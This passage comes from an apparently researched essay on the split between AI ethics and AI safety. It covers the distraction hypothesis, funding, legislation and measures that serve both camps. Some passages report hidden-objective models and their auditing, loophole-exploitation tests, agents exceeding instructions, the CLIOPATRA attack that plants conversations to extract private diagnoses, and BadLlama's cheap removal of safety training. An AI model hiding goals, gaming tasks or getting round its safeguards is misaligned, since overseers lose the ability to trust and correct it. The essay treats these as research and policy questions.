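Nobody can have direct evidence for the last step, because every government so far has needed people to staff its army and police. Countries have regained public control after losing it. South Korea and Taiwan went from dictatorship to democracy, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute partly to both having invested in educating their citizens. They fear that a government with capable AI would not need educated citizens, or obedient soldiers, in the same way. This is a plausible but untested reason to think that a future loss of control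 could be permanent.

Both accounts also have to explain why people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both describe only feedback that makes things worse, and portray a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh expects citizens to resist surveillance, though she thinks governments would respond with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to protect their jobs through politics, and companies to use their growing wealth to defeat them.

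The disagreement comes down to how strong the opposition is. Suppose that when the public loses one unit of influence, companies use their advantage to take a further g units, then g² more, and so on. If g is less than 1, then

total loss = 1 / (1 − g)

At g = 0.5, the public loses 2 units in total, and at g = 0.9 it loses 10. If g reaches 1, the loss has no limit. Strikes, court cases and new laws reduce g. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, and opposition to data centres grew across party lines in 2026. Nobody has measured g, so nobody knows whether such resistance is enough. Jedlička is not wholly reassured by opposition either, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

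### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People don't have to accept any of this to cooperate. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but for different reasons. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights held incompatible religious and political beliefs, but they agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute behind it is unlikely to end soon. They suggest that the two communities could cooperate on subjects such as military AI, disinformation and tools of social control.

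Supporting the same measure for different reasons requires less agreement than a shared risk chart, because neither side has to treat the other's fears as reasonable. EFF, for example, supported Anthropic in court over the company's limit on surveillance of Americans. EFF wanted to protect privacy, while one of Anthropic's reasons was that Claude might collect more than its user intended. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that a broad range of people supported, including one seeking legal protection for independent AI testers.

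Stix and Maas also use historical cases to argue for cooperation. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists and social scientists jointly opposed missile defences that they thought would make nuclear war more likely, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, split publicly in 2003, and the press reduced their field to a quarrel between two men. These cases suggest that cooperation is useful, but they cannot show how much the scientists' unity contributed, because the examples are few and selected, and a treaty between superpowers has many causes.

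Stix and Maas acknowledge that agreements of this kind have several weaknesses. These agreements may break down when circumstances change, because the parties never discussed how far they agreed. EFF and Anthropic agreed on a limit, but EFF wants Congress to set such limits rather than leave them to private contracts. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have produced a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as a promise that developers will act responsibly. It suppresses the argument about principles without obliging anyone to do anything, so Stix and Maas want agreements to name specific measures.

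### Measuring the split

Two studies have tried to measure how far apart the communities are. For one of them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, up to July 2025. They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One score measured how seriously the paper engaged with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. The other measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns in one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four groups:

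| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The first group contains 95.4% of the papers, leaving aside 19 whose full text was not online.

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These included all 172 that the model had at first placed in the three small groups, and 100 chosen at random from the large one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

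κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. If two raters would agree by chance on 40% of papers, for example, a kappa of 0.48 means they agreed on about 69%. Where their scores differed from the model's, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are not an independent check, because by then the researchers had seen the model's scores and reasons.

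The count of 59 bridging papers is therefore uncertain. Even if all 100 randomly chosen papers had been in the right group, about 3% of the large group could still be in the wrong one. That 3% is about 100 papers, which is more than the bridging group contains. The larger finding would still hold, because moving 100 papers would reduce the share of disengaged papers only to 92.6%.

It is less clear what disengagement means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but their scores can only show that a paper doesn't deal with it. Someone measuring the error rate of a face-recognition program, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The study does suggest that open hostility is rare in research papers, since only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers fell into the confrontational group.

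Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were off the subject. In the remaining 6,442 papers, 83.1% of the pairs of researchers who had written together were in the same field.

This figure depends on the keywords used to classify papers. A paper with only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. Researchers are classified the same way, based on their papers. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase can make a paper mixed. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, though researchers in any field might use them. By this method, 51% of the 4,564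 authors with at least two papers were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller do not say how they counted mixed authors' ties, but they seem to have assigned each mixed author to one field. By their definitions, a pure safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never written one with a safety keyword. Every paper has at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, and every tie between the fields must involve a mixed author. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stay within their field. If everyone belongs to one field or the other, this implies about 36 ties between the fields and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety. The share within a field is then 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published figure.

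If so, two people who each write about both subjects can count as colleagues in one field. Co-authors are also likely to get the same label, because a joint paper's keywords count towards each author's label. The 83.1% is reasonable evidence that researchers mostly write with people whose interests resemble their own, but much weaker evidence that they avoid the other field's subjects. The 51% suggests that many do not avoid them, although loose keywords probably inflate that number too.

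The study also found that ethics researchers were no better connected to one another than to safety researchers, which makes the gap look smaller. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, Roytburg and Miller could connect 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. The figure for pairs of safety researchers was 23.6%.

### Joining problems without merging communities

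Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to become one discipline, with joint conference sessions and tests that check a model's fairness and resistance to misuse together. But a shared vocabulary could hide real disagreements. "Alignment" can already mean either keeping control of a superintelligent system or removing bias from a hiring program. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling a biased decision about someone's job or credit a "misalignment" makes it sound less serious than it is. The word also hides the question of whose wishes a system should follow when people want different things.

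Researchers and companies can also borrow the other field's language without changing what they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may mention the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover". The idea of accumulative risk similarly tempts people who study social harms, because almost any harm might contribute to a future collapse, and describing it that way could attract attention and money. But if every harm counts as existential, the word no longer helps set priorities. Calling a harm existential also gives the wrong reason for acting on it. Detroit owed Robert Williams compensation because its officers had wrongly arrested him, whether or not such arrests make civilisation more fragile.

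Merging the two fields could also weaken specialised work, because a researcher who has to satisfy reviewers from both may spend less time on the difficult part of either subject. Separate communities can also pursue different ideas, which is useful when nobody knows which are right.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh answer these objections by distinguishing joint work on shared problems from merging communities or worldviews. They recommend only the joint work, and accept that merging communities or worldviews may be neither possible nor desirable. They also accept that confrontation or separate work is sometimes better. Stix and Maas also see no need for a full merger, and expect some projects to matter to only one group.

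Both fields need to know whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Ethics researchers have found that many standard tests lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a word such as "not". The two groups could develop better methods together even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

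So far, the few papers that bridge the fields have mostly dealt with questions about values. About 31% of these 59 papers concern moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None concerns making models robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. This may be because robustness looks purely technical, although a defence can affect some groups of users more than others. Shared problems also cover only part of what each field studies. A funder would still have to decide how much to spend on helping people falsely accused by software and how much on detecting deceptive models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine how funders make such choices.

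## Does concern about one take attention and money from the other?

The distraction hypothesis, which critics such as Timnit Gebru support, is the claim that concern about existential risk reduces the concern, money or action devoted to addressing social harms. It covers several effects. People who read about extinction might worry less about social harms. Donors and researchers might move their money and careers into technical safety. Lawmakers might hold hearings on superintelligence instead of privacy. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, voters could care about wrongful arrests as much as ever while their legislature stopped discussing them.

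Researchers have run experiments on whether concern about one reduces public concern about the other, but there is much less evidence about money and legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore calls the distraction hypothesis contested. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in the institutions that set agendas and award grants.

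### What headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. One group read five headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

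Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The existential headlines changed the ratings as follows, with adjusted p-values in brackets:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
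| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if none of the headlines had any effect. The adjustment raises each p-value to allow for this.

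The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Five of the six results for immediate harms also rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The exception was the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and missed the threshold for significance by 0.001. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, but Study 3, which had more participants, did not replicate it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so it rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, at least for the people it tested.

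The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences between the studies may have affected them. In Study 2, half of the participants were British and each participant rated one immediate harm chosen at random, whereas in Study 3 all were American and rated every harm on the list. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could still be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore slightly overstated. The paper's more careful claim is that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

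Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even when they had just read about extinction. But they rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they took the end of humanity literally. A ten-point scale may not show how much people would give up to prevent each harm.

This matters because the worry about distraction assumes that attention and money are limited, while someone filling in a survey can give every danger a ten. The experiment showed people headlines, so it could not detect which stories a newspaper drops to make room for a warning about extinction. It also exposed people only once, for a few minutes, so it cannot show what years of such coverage do. Finally, it measured ratings, not whether people later vote, donate or go to a council meeting about licence-plate cameras.

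Longer exposure would make a better test if researchers asked about both kinds of harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, before and after the talk, on how large the existential risk was and how high a priority it should be. Asking the same questions about surveillance or jobs would also have tested whether the talk drew concern away from those harms, though people who attend such a talk are hardly typical.

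### Which risks people rank highest

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did force people to choose. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

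Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, although it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Wording also mattered, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so better writing might have raised existential risk's rank.

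Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction and want the public to demand regulation. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will build support for rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. If they are right, attention to a social harm can help the cause of AI safety instead of competing with it. But a message test only measures which appeals work best, so it cannot show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less concerned about jobs.

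Polls since then have found a lot of concern about both. In an October 2026 poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that a majority expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

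When pollsters make people choose between AI risks, loss of control usually comes second. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. These answers don't clearly favor social harms over technical safety, because "people using AI to harm humanity" includes a terrorist designing a virus, which AI safety researchers also study. None of these polls asked people to rank every risk in one list, so they show at most that Americans worry somewhat more about jobs and human misuse than about losing control of AI.

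Trends over time are more relevant to whether one concern distracts from the other. Warnings of extinction have been prominent since 2023, yet Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose in every age group between 2024 and June 2026, including from 61% to 73% among those under 30. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined the warnings, yet the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in Quinnipiac's polling, barely changed since March. Concern about jobs might have risen even faster without the warnings, but they clearly did not stop people from worrying about jobs.

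In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who was closer to the safety community than to its critics had made an early attempt to check the hypothesis against this kind of real-world evidence, using data on Google searches, social media followers, grants and policy. Several well-known AI ethics advocates gained followers faster during that spring's alarm about extinction. Interest in existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations studied in connection with social harms. It seemed to raise interest in Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group founded by Joy Buolamwini, and to lower interest in copyright and in the phrase "AI ethics".

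These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, apart from general interest in AI. A new chatbot or a copyright lawsuit could easily violate this assumption. The evidence is weak, as the researcher said, but it showed no sign of a large fall in interest.

### Where the money goes

Donation totals are hard to compare because donors define their subjects differently and some figures are for planned donations. Most of the safety figures below come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* gives the figure for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* reports the $500 million pledge for work on social harms, and Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* reports the first grants.

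| Donor | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | $28 million | Recorded grants for technical safety only, 68% of them for tests and benchmarks |
| Longview, 2025 | Over $60 million | Money it directed, more than double the 2024 figure |
| Longview, 2026 | About $350 million | An estimate that doubles the growth in its published total from January to June |
| Macroscopic, 2026 | $100 million | Planned donations, according to a job advertisement |
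| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Planned donations |
| Humanity AI, over five years | $500 million | Pledges by ten foundations for work on AI and society |
| Humanity AI, May 2026 | Over $18 million | First grants from the coalition's shared fund |

Adding these rows together would not give a reliable total. Longview may direct money that another donor also counts, and some of the money classed as safety funding pays for policy work or training researchers. Coefficient Giving also makes grants it does not publish. Adding figures from recipients would count the same dollars again. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research group from several donors, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

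The figure for social harms is even rougher. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*, a member of Humanity AI has to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, protecting artists, work and personal security. A foundation could qualify without spending anything on police surveillance or biased software. But the total leaves out what unions and civil liberties groups spend from their general budgets to fight such harms. Neither side's figures include spending by companies and governments.

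Even so, donors to technical safety probably plan to spend several hundred million dollars in 2026, compared with about $100 million a year from Humanity AI. Shulman and Thornley's estimate that less than $100 million a year goes to preventing an AI catastrophe looks out of date. The gap between safety and Humanity AI may also grow. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a "funding shock" and cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon have $37–100 billion a year to spend, though only some of it would go to AI safety.

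A larger total for safety does not show that the money was diverted from work on social harms. The named members of Humanity AI, such as the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, are not among the main donors to safety. The 2023 check found that Ford and MacArthur had kept giving to AI ethics groups after that spring's alarm. In 2021, Ford awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three, raising its support from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

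That support has continued. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* lists DAIR and the AI Now Institute among the groups that received $500,000 each in 2026. The 2023 and Humanity AI pledges may overlap, so adding them together could count some money twice. Still, they make it hard to argue that alarm about extinction caused funding for its critics to collapse. The alarm may even have helped those critics get funding, if foundations wanted to offer the public a different account of what is wrong with AI.

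It is still possible that these groups would have received more without the alarm. Displacement can be defined as

(spending on social harms without the alarm − actual spending) / increase in safety spending due to the alarm

Suppose alarm about AI safety raises safety spending by $200 million, while spending on social harms grows from $50 million to $80 million. If social harms spending would otherwise have grown to $100 million, the alarm displaced $20 million, or 10% of the added safety spending. If it would have reached $80 million anyway, the alarm displaced nothing. We can't tell which happened from the published totals, because they are the same in both cases.

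Grant records could show whether funding for AI safety takes money from work on social harms. Researchers could list every AI grant that a large set of foundations made for several years before and after the spring of 2023, classify each by purpose, and compare foundations that started funding safety with similar ones that did not. If the foundations that started funding safety then cut their grants for social harms relative to the others, that would be good evidence of displacement. Rejected applications would be even more revealing, but foundations rarely publish them.

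Safety funding can draw people away from work on social harms even when the money comes from entirely new donors. A computer scientist who could audit welfare software may choose a better-paid job testing models for deception. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Researchers could track people who published at AI ethics conferences before 2023 and see how many moved to safety as salaries rose. They would also have to ask students which fields they had considered, since people who never entered a field don't appear in its publications.

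### Lawmakers' time

Lawmakers have limited time, so distraction is more plausible among them than among survey respondents. American state governments show little sign of it. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined reports from 18 state committees on AI, all but one of them from about 2023 or later. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports and privacy in 44%. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, although 48% of the research literature used for comparison did.

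Counting mentions is a crude measure, since a mention can be a sentence or a chapter. But the committees did neglect some social harms. Only 16% mentioned the concentration of power, compared with 41% of the literature, and environmental harm was neglected to a similar degree. Fear of superintelligence cannot explain this, because the reports did not discuss superintelligence. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees wrote in more depth about benefits than risks, and that industry was well represented among the people they heard from. In New Jersey, 19 of 35 outside contributors came from companies.

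*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States Senate. Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses came mostly from the technology industry, and they and the senators kept returning to AI's enormous benefits, its inevitability and the contest with China. Leach thinks this pushed existing harms aside. If so, promises distracted the senators more than warnings did, though the two can be hard to separate. Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, told the senators that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. A senator who believes that AI will be immensely powerful has a reason both to fear it and to overlook the harm it does in the meantime.

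The strongest example of crowding out comes from diplomacy. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing bodies were already handling those harms, and that an international summit should concentrate on dangers no country can face alone. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once believed the distraction argument, now says he was wrong. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's influence on policy since that order, even though they rarely cooperate.

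*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that broad protections against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared from state legislation that year. Legislators had mostly turned to other social harms, such as risks to children and the cost of data centres. They proposed more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, while only a handful of states introduced bills on the most capable models. The Trump administration had also threatened to challenge state AI laws it considered burdensome, while exempting child safety and data centres. That threat is a simpler explanation for the change than legislators being distracted by fear of extinction.

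Counting bills is an unreliable way to measure attention. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 state bills in 2025, while other trackers found more than 1,000. The smaller count left out bills on elections, housing and public education, among other subjects, so it would miss much of the work on social harms. Many bills also die without debate.

Committee time would be a better measure. Researchers could use transcripts to count the minutes lawmakers spent on each subject before and after a surge of warnings. They would need to report hours as well as shares. Suppose a committee spends 50 hours on AI before a surge, including 15 on privacy, and 100 hours afterward, including 20 on privacy. Privacy's share falls from 30% to 20%, but the time spent on it rises by a third. The warnings would have distracted the committee from privacy only if it would otherwise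 have spent even more time on it.

Researchers could try this with the surge of September 2026, although the midterm elections that November also changed what politicians talked about. Comparing legislatures where the warnings got a lot of coverage with those where they got little would help separate the effect of the warnings from that of the elections. Most states had finished their sessions by July, so their first useful records will come from 2027.

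## Where a remedy for one set of problems helps or harms the other

Even if a legislature has time to address both privacy and misalignment, a measure that helps with one can make the other worse. Other measures can help with both, but usually only if they are designed to.

### Measures that can serve both

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude, without showing them any conversations. Before publishing the data, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to extract private information from the data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists what counted as a leak: linking an identifiable person to something they discussed with Claude, inferring a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group such as a congregation, or revealing an organisation's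 secrets. The specialists found no such leak, but they did work out that one group of conversations involved a particular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to require more users per group.

These tests could not have shown whether Claude cheats or deceives people. An audit of both would need several kinds of test:

| Test | Could it catch a privacy leak? | Could it catch misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
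| Give the model the start of a training document and see whether it copies the rest | Yes | No |
| Try to identify users from published summaries | Yes | No |
| Check which employees opened users' conversations | Yes | No |
| Plant a loophole in a task and see whether the model uses it | No | Yes |
| Compare what the model did with what it told the user | Rarely | Yes |
| Record everything an agent sends to outside systems | Yes, if it sends personal data | Yes, if it exceeds its instructions |

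Only the last test does much for both sets of problems, but every auditor needs access to the company and freedom to publish. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If such access extends to records of ordinary use, evaluators will see what customers typed, so a company should log which records the evaluators open, as it should for employees.

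A public register of incidents could also help with both social harms and technical safety problems, depending on what counts as an incident. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents attributed to a model. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. The Texas officer's camera search for a woman who had had an abortion probably would not, because the software worked and the police, not its developer, decided to use it that way. A register that covered social harms would have to take reports from the organisations that use AI and from the people it affects. Some of those people, such as applicants rejected by hiring software, would first have to learn that software was involved.

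Aviation has a useful precedent for getting people to report their own mistakes. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and removes their names, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. The same approach would suit an engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet, but it would be wrong to waive penalties for a company that chose to break privacy law.

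Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent both kinds of harm, but the damages have to be calculated differently. Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. If a model did $1 million of damage, and the same behaviour had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion, the court would add $10 million to the award. However, nobody can estimate that probability well. In many privacy violations, each victim loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Illinois therefore sets damages of at least $1,000 for each violation of its law on biometric data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about face recognition under that law.

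Whistleblowers have exposed both social harms and safety problems. In 2021 Frances Haugen released Facebook's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it, at the risk of losing valuable shares. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. Haugen's lawyers accused Facebook of misleading its investors, which is illegal, although the public cared mainly about the teenagers. A law that protected people who report seriously dangerous conduct, even when it is legal, would help employees worried about surveillance as well as those worried about misalignment.

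Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, is the best technical example of a measure that helps with both sets of problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, while the team without access to the model's internals or training data failed. In another 2025 paper, Adam Karvonen and Marks found that models choosing job applicants discriminated by race and sex, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. In openly available models, they found and neutralised the internal signals for race and sex, which cut the gap to below 2.5%. But these tools can also harm privacy. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) read a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, sex,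 education and wealth. They built a display to show users these estimates, but a company could use the same method to profile its users.

### Scanning conversations for misuse

Some misuse is visible only across many accounts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Clio, the system that found them, works in five steps:

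1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers.
3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
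5. A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts using Clio see only its summaries. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the summaries. In another test, Clio put 94% of almost 20,000 invented conversations in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a government that obtained its citizens' conversations could easily afford to search them for dissent. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that similar systems could threaten civil liberties.

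When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it omits steps 3 and 5 and can trace the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff see these results and may then read suspicious conversations. Anthropic promises on a help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses one person's behaviour, but this promise applies only when it uses Clio to study broad patterns.

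Even the summaries of broad patterns can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio and added invented medical conversations to a sample of 1,000 real ones. They simulated an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom and plants conversations to make the system's summaries reveal the diagnosis. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model given only the known facts. A cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary revealed the disease, did so in 17% of cases and was always right. With 100,000 conversations in the sample, the cautious attacker succeeded in only 2% of cases, even when given five symptoms.

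Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because an outsider would not know when a study was running and most planted conversations would never enter the sample. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000. An attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 49,000, and the victim's conversation would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that criminals already create conversations on a large scale, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument is stronger against a stranger who wants a particular person's diagnosis than against an insider who would accept any victim.

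Larger minimum groups would make the attack harder, and Annamalai and colleagues want a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. But a system that reveals almost nothing about any one person cannot identify a lone user who is designing a virus. Clio has no formal guarantee, and Tamkin and colleagues still say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Catching such a user requires a filter that checks each conversation separately, which is much more intrusive.

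People who favour such filters point out that a company may be the only one able to notice the danger. Opponents object that innocent people lose their privacy, and that some will stop asking about embarrassing symptoms if they think an employee may read the question. Anthropic's filters have wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, staff could read about 10,000 innocent conversations a day. A second automated check that caught 99% of these mistakes would reduce that number to 100, but it would also clear some guilty users. The company can limit the remaining harm by quickly deleting unflagged conversations and letting users appeal.

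### Identity checks for powerful models

On 12 June 2026 the White House issued a directive barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A company that doesn't know who its users are cannot exclude only some of them, or keep out a criminal who opens a new account after every ban.

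But a person planning to leave a violent spouse, or an employee wondering whether to report a crime, has good reason not to give a name. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. Hackers can also steal the documents that companies collect. In 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Well-organised criminals can buy stolen identities, so identity checks may burden honest users more than the people they are meant to stop.

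One way to reduce this loss of anonymity is to require identity checks only for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software, and leave ordinary use anonymous. Another is to separate the check from the account with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s. A separate organisation examines the user's passport. The user's device generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to that organisation, which signs it without being able to read it. The device then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number, and the AI company accepts this as proof that the organisation checked the passport. The company doesn't learn the user's name, and the organisation can't tell which account belongs to the user.

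If each person can get only one such number a year, someone who is banned cannot immediately return. But police could not trace a user who commits a serious crime, and users could sell their numbers. What people write may also identify them, as it did for most of the Hacker News users Lermen and colleagues investigated.

### Limits on open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then take the model back or monitor how people use it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

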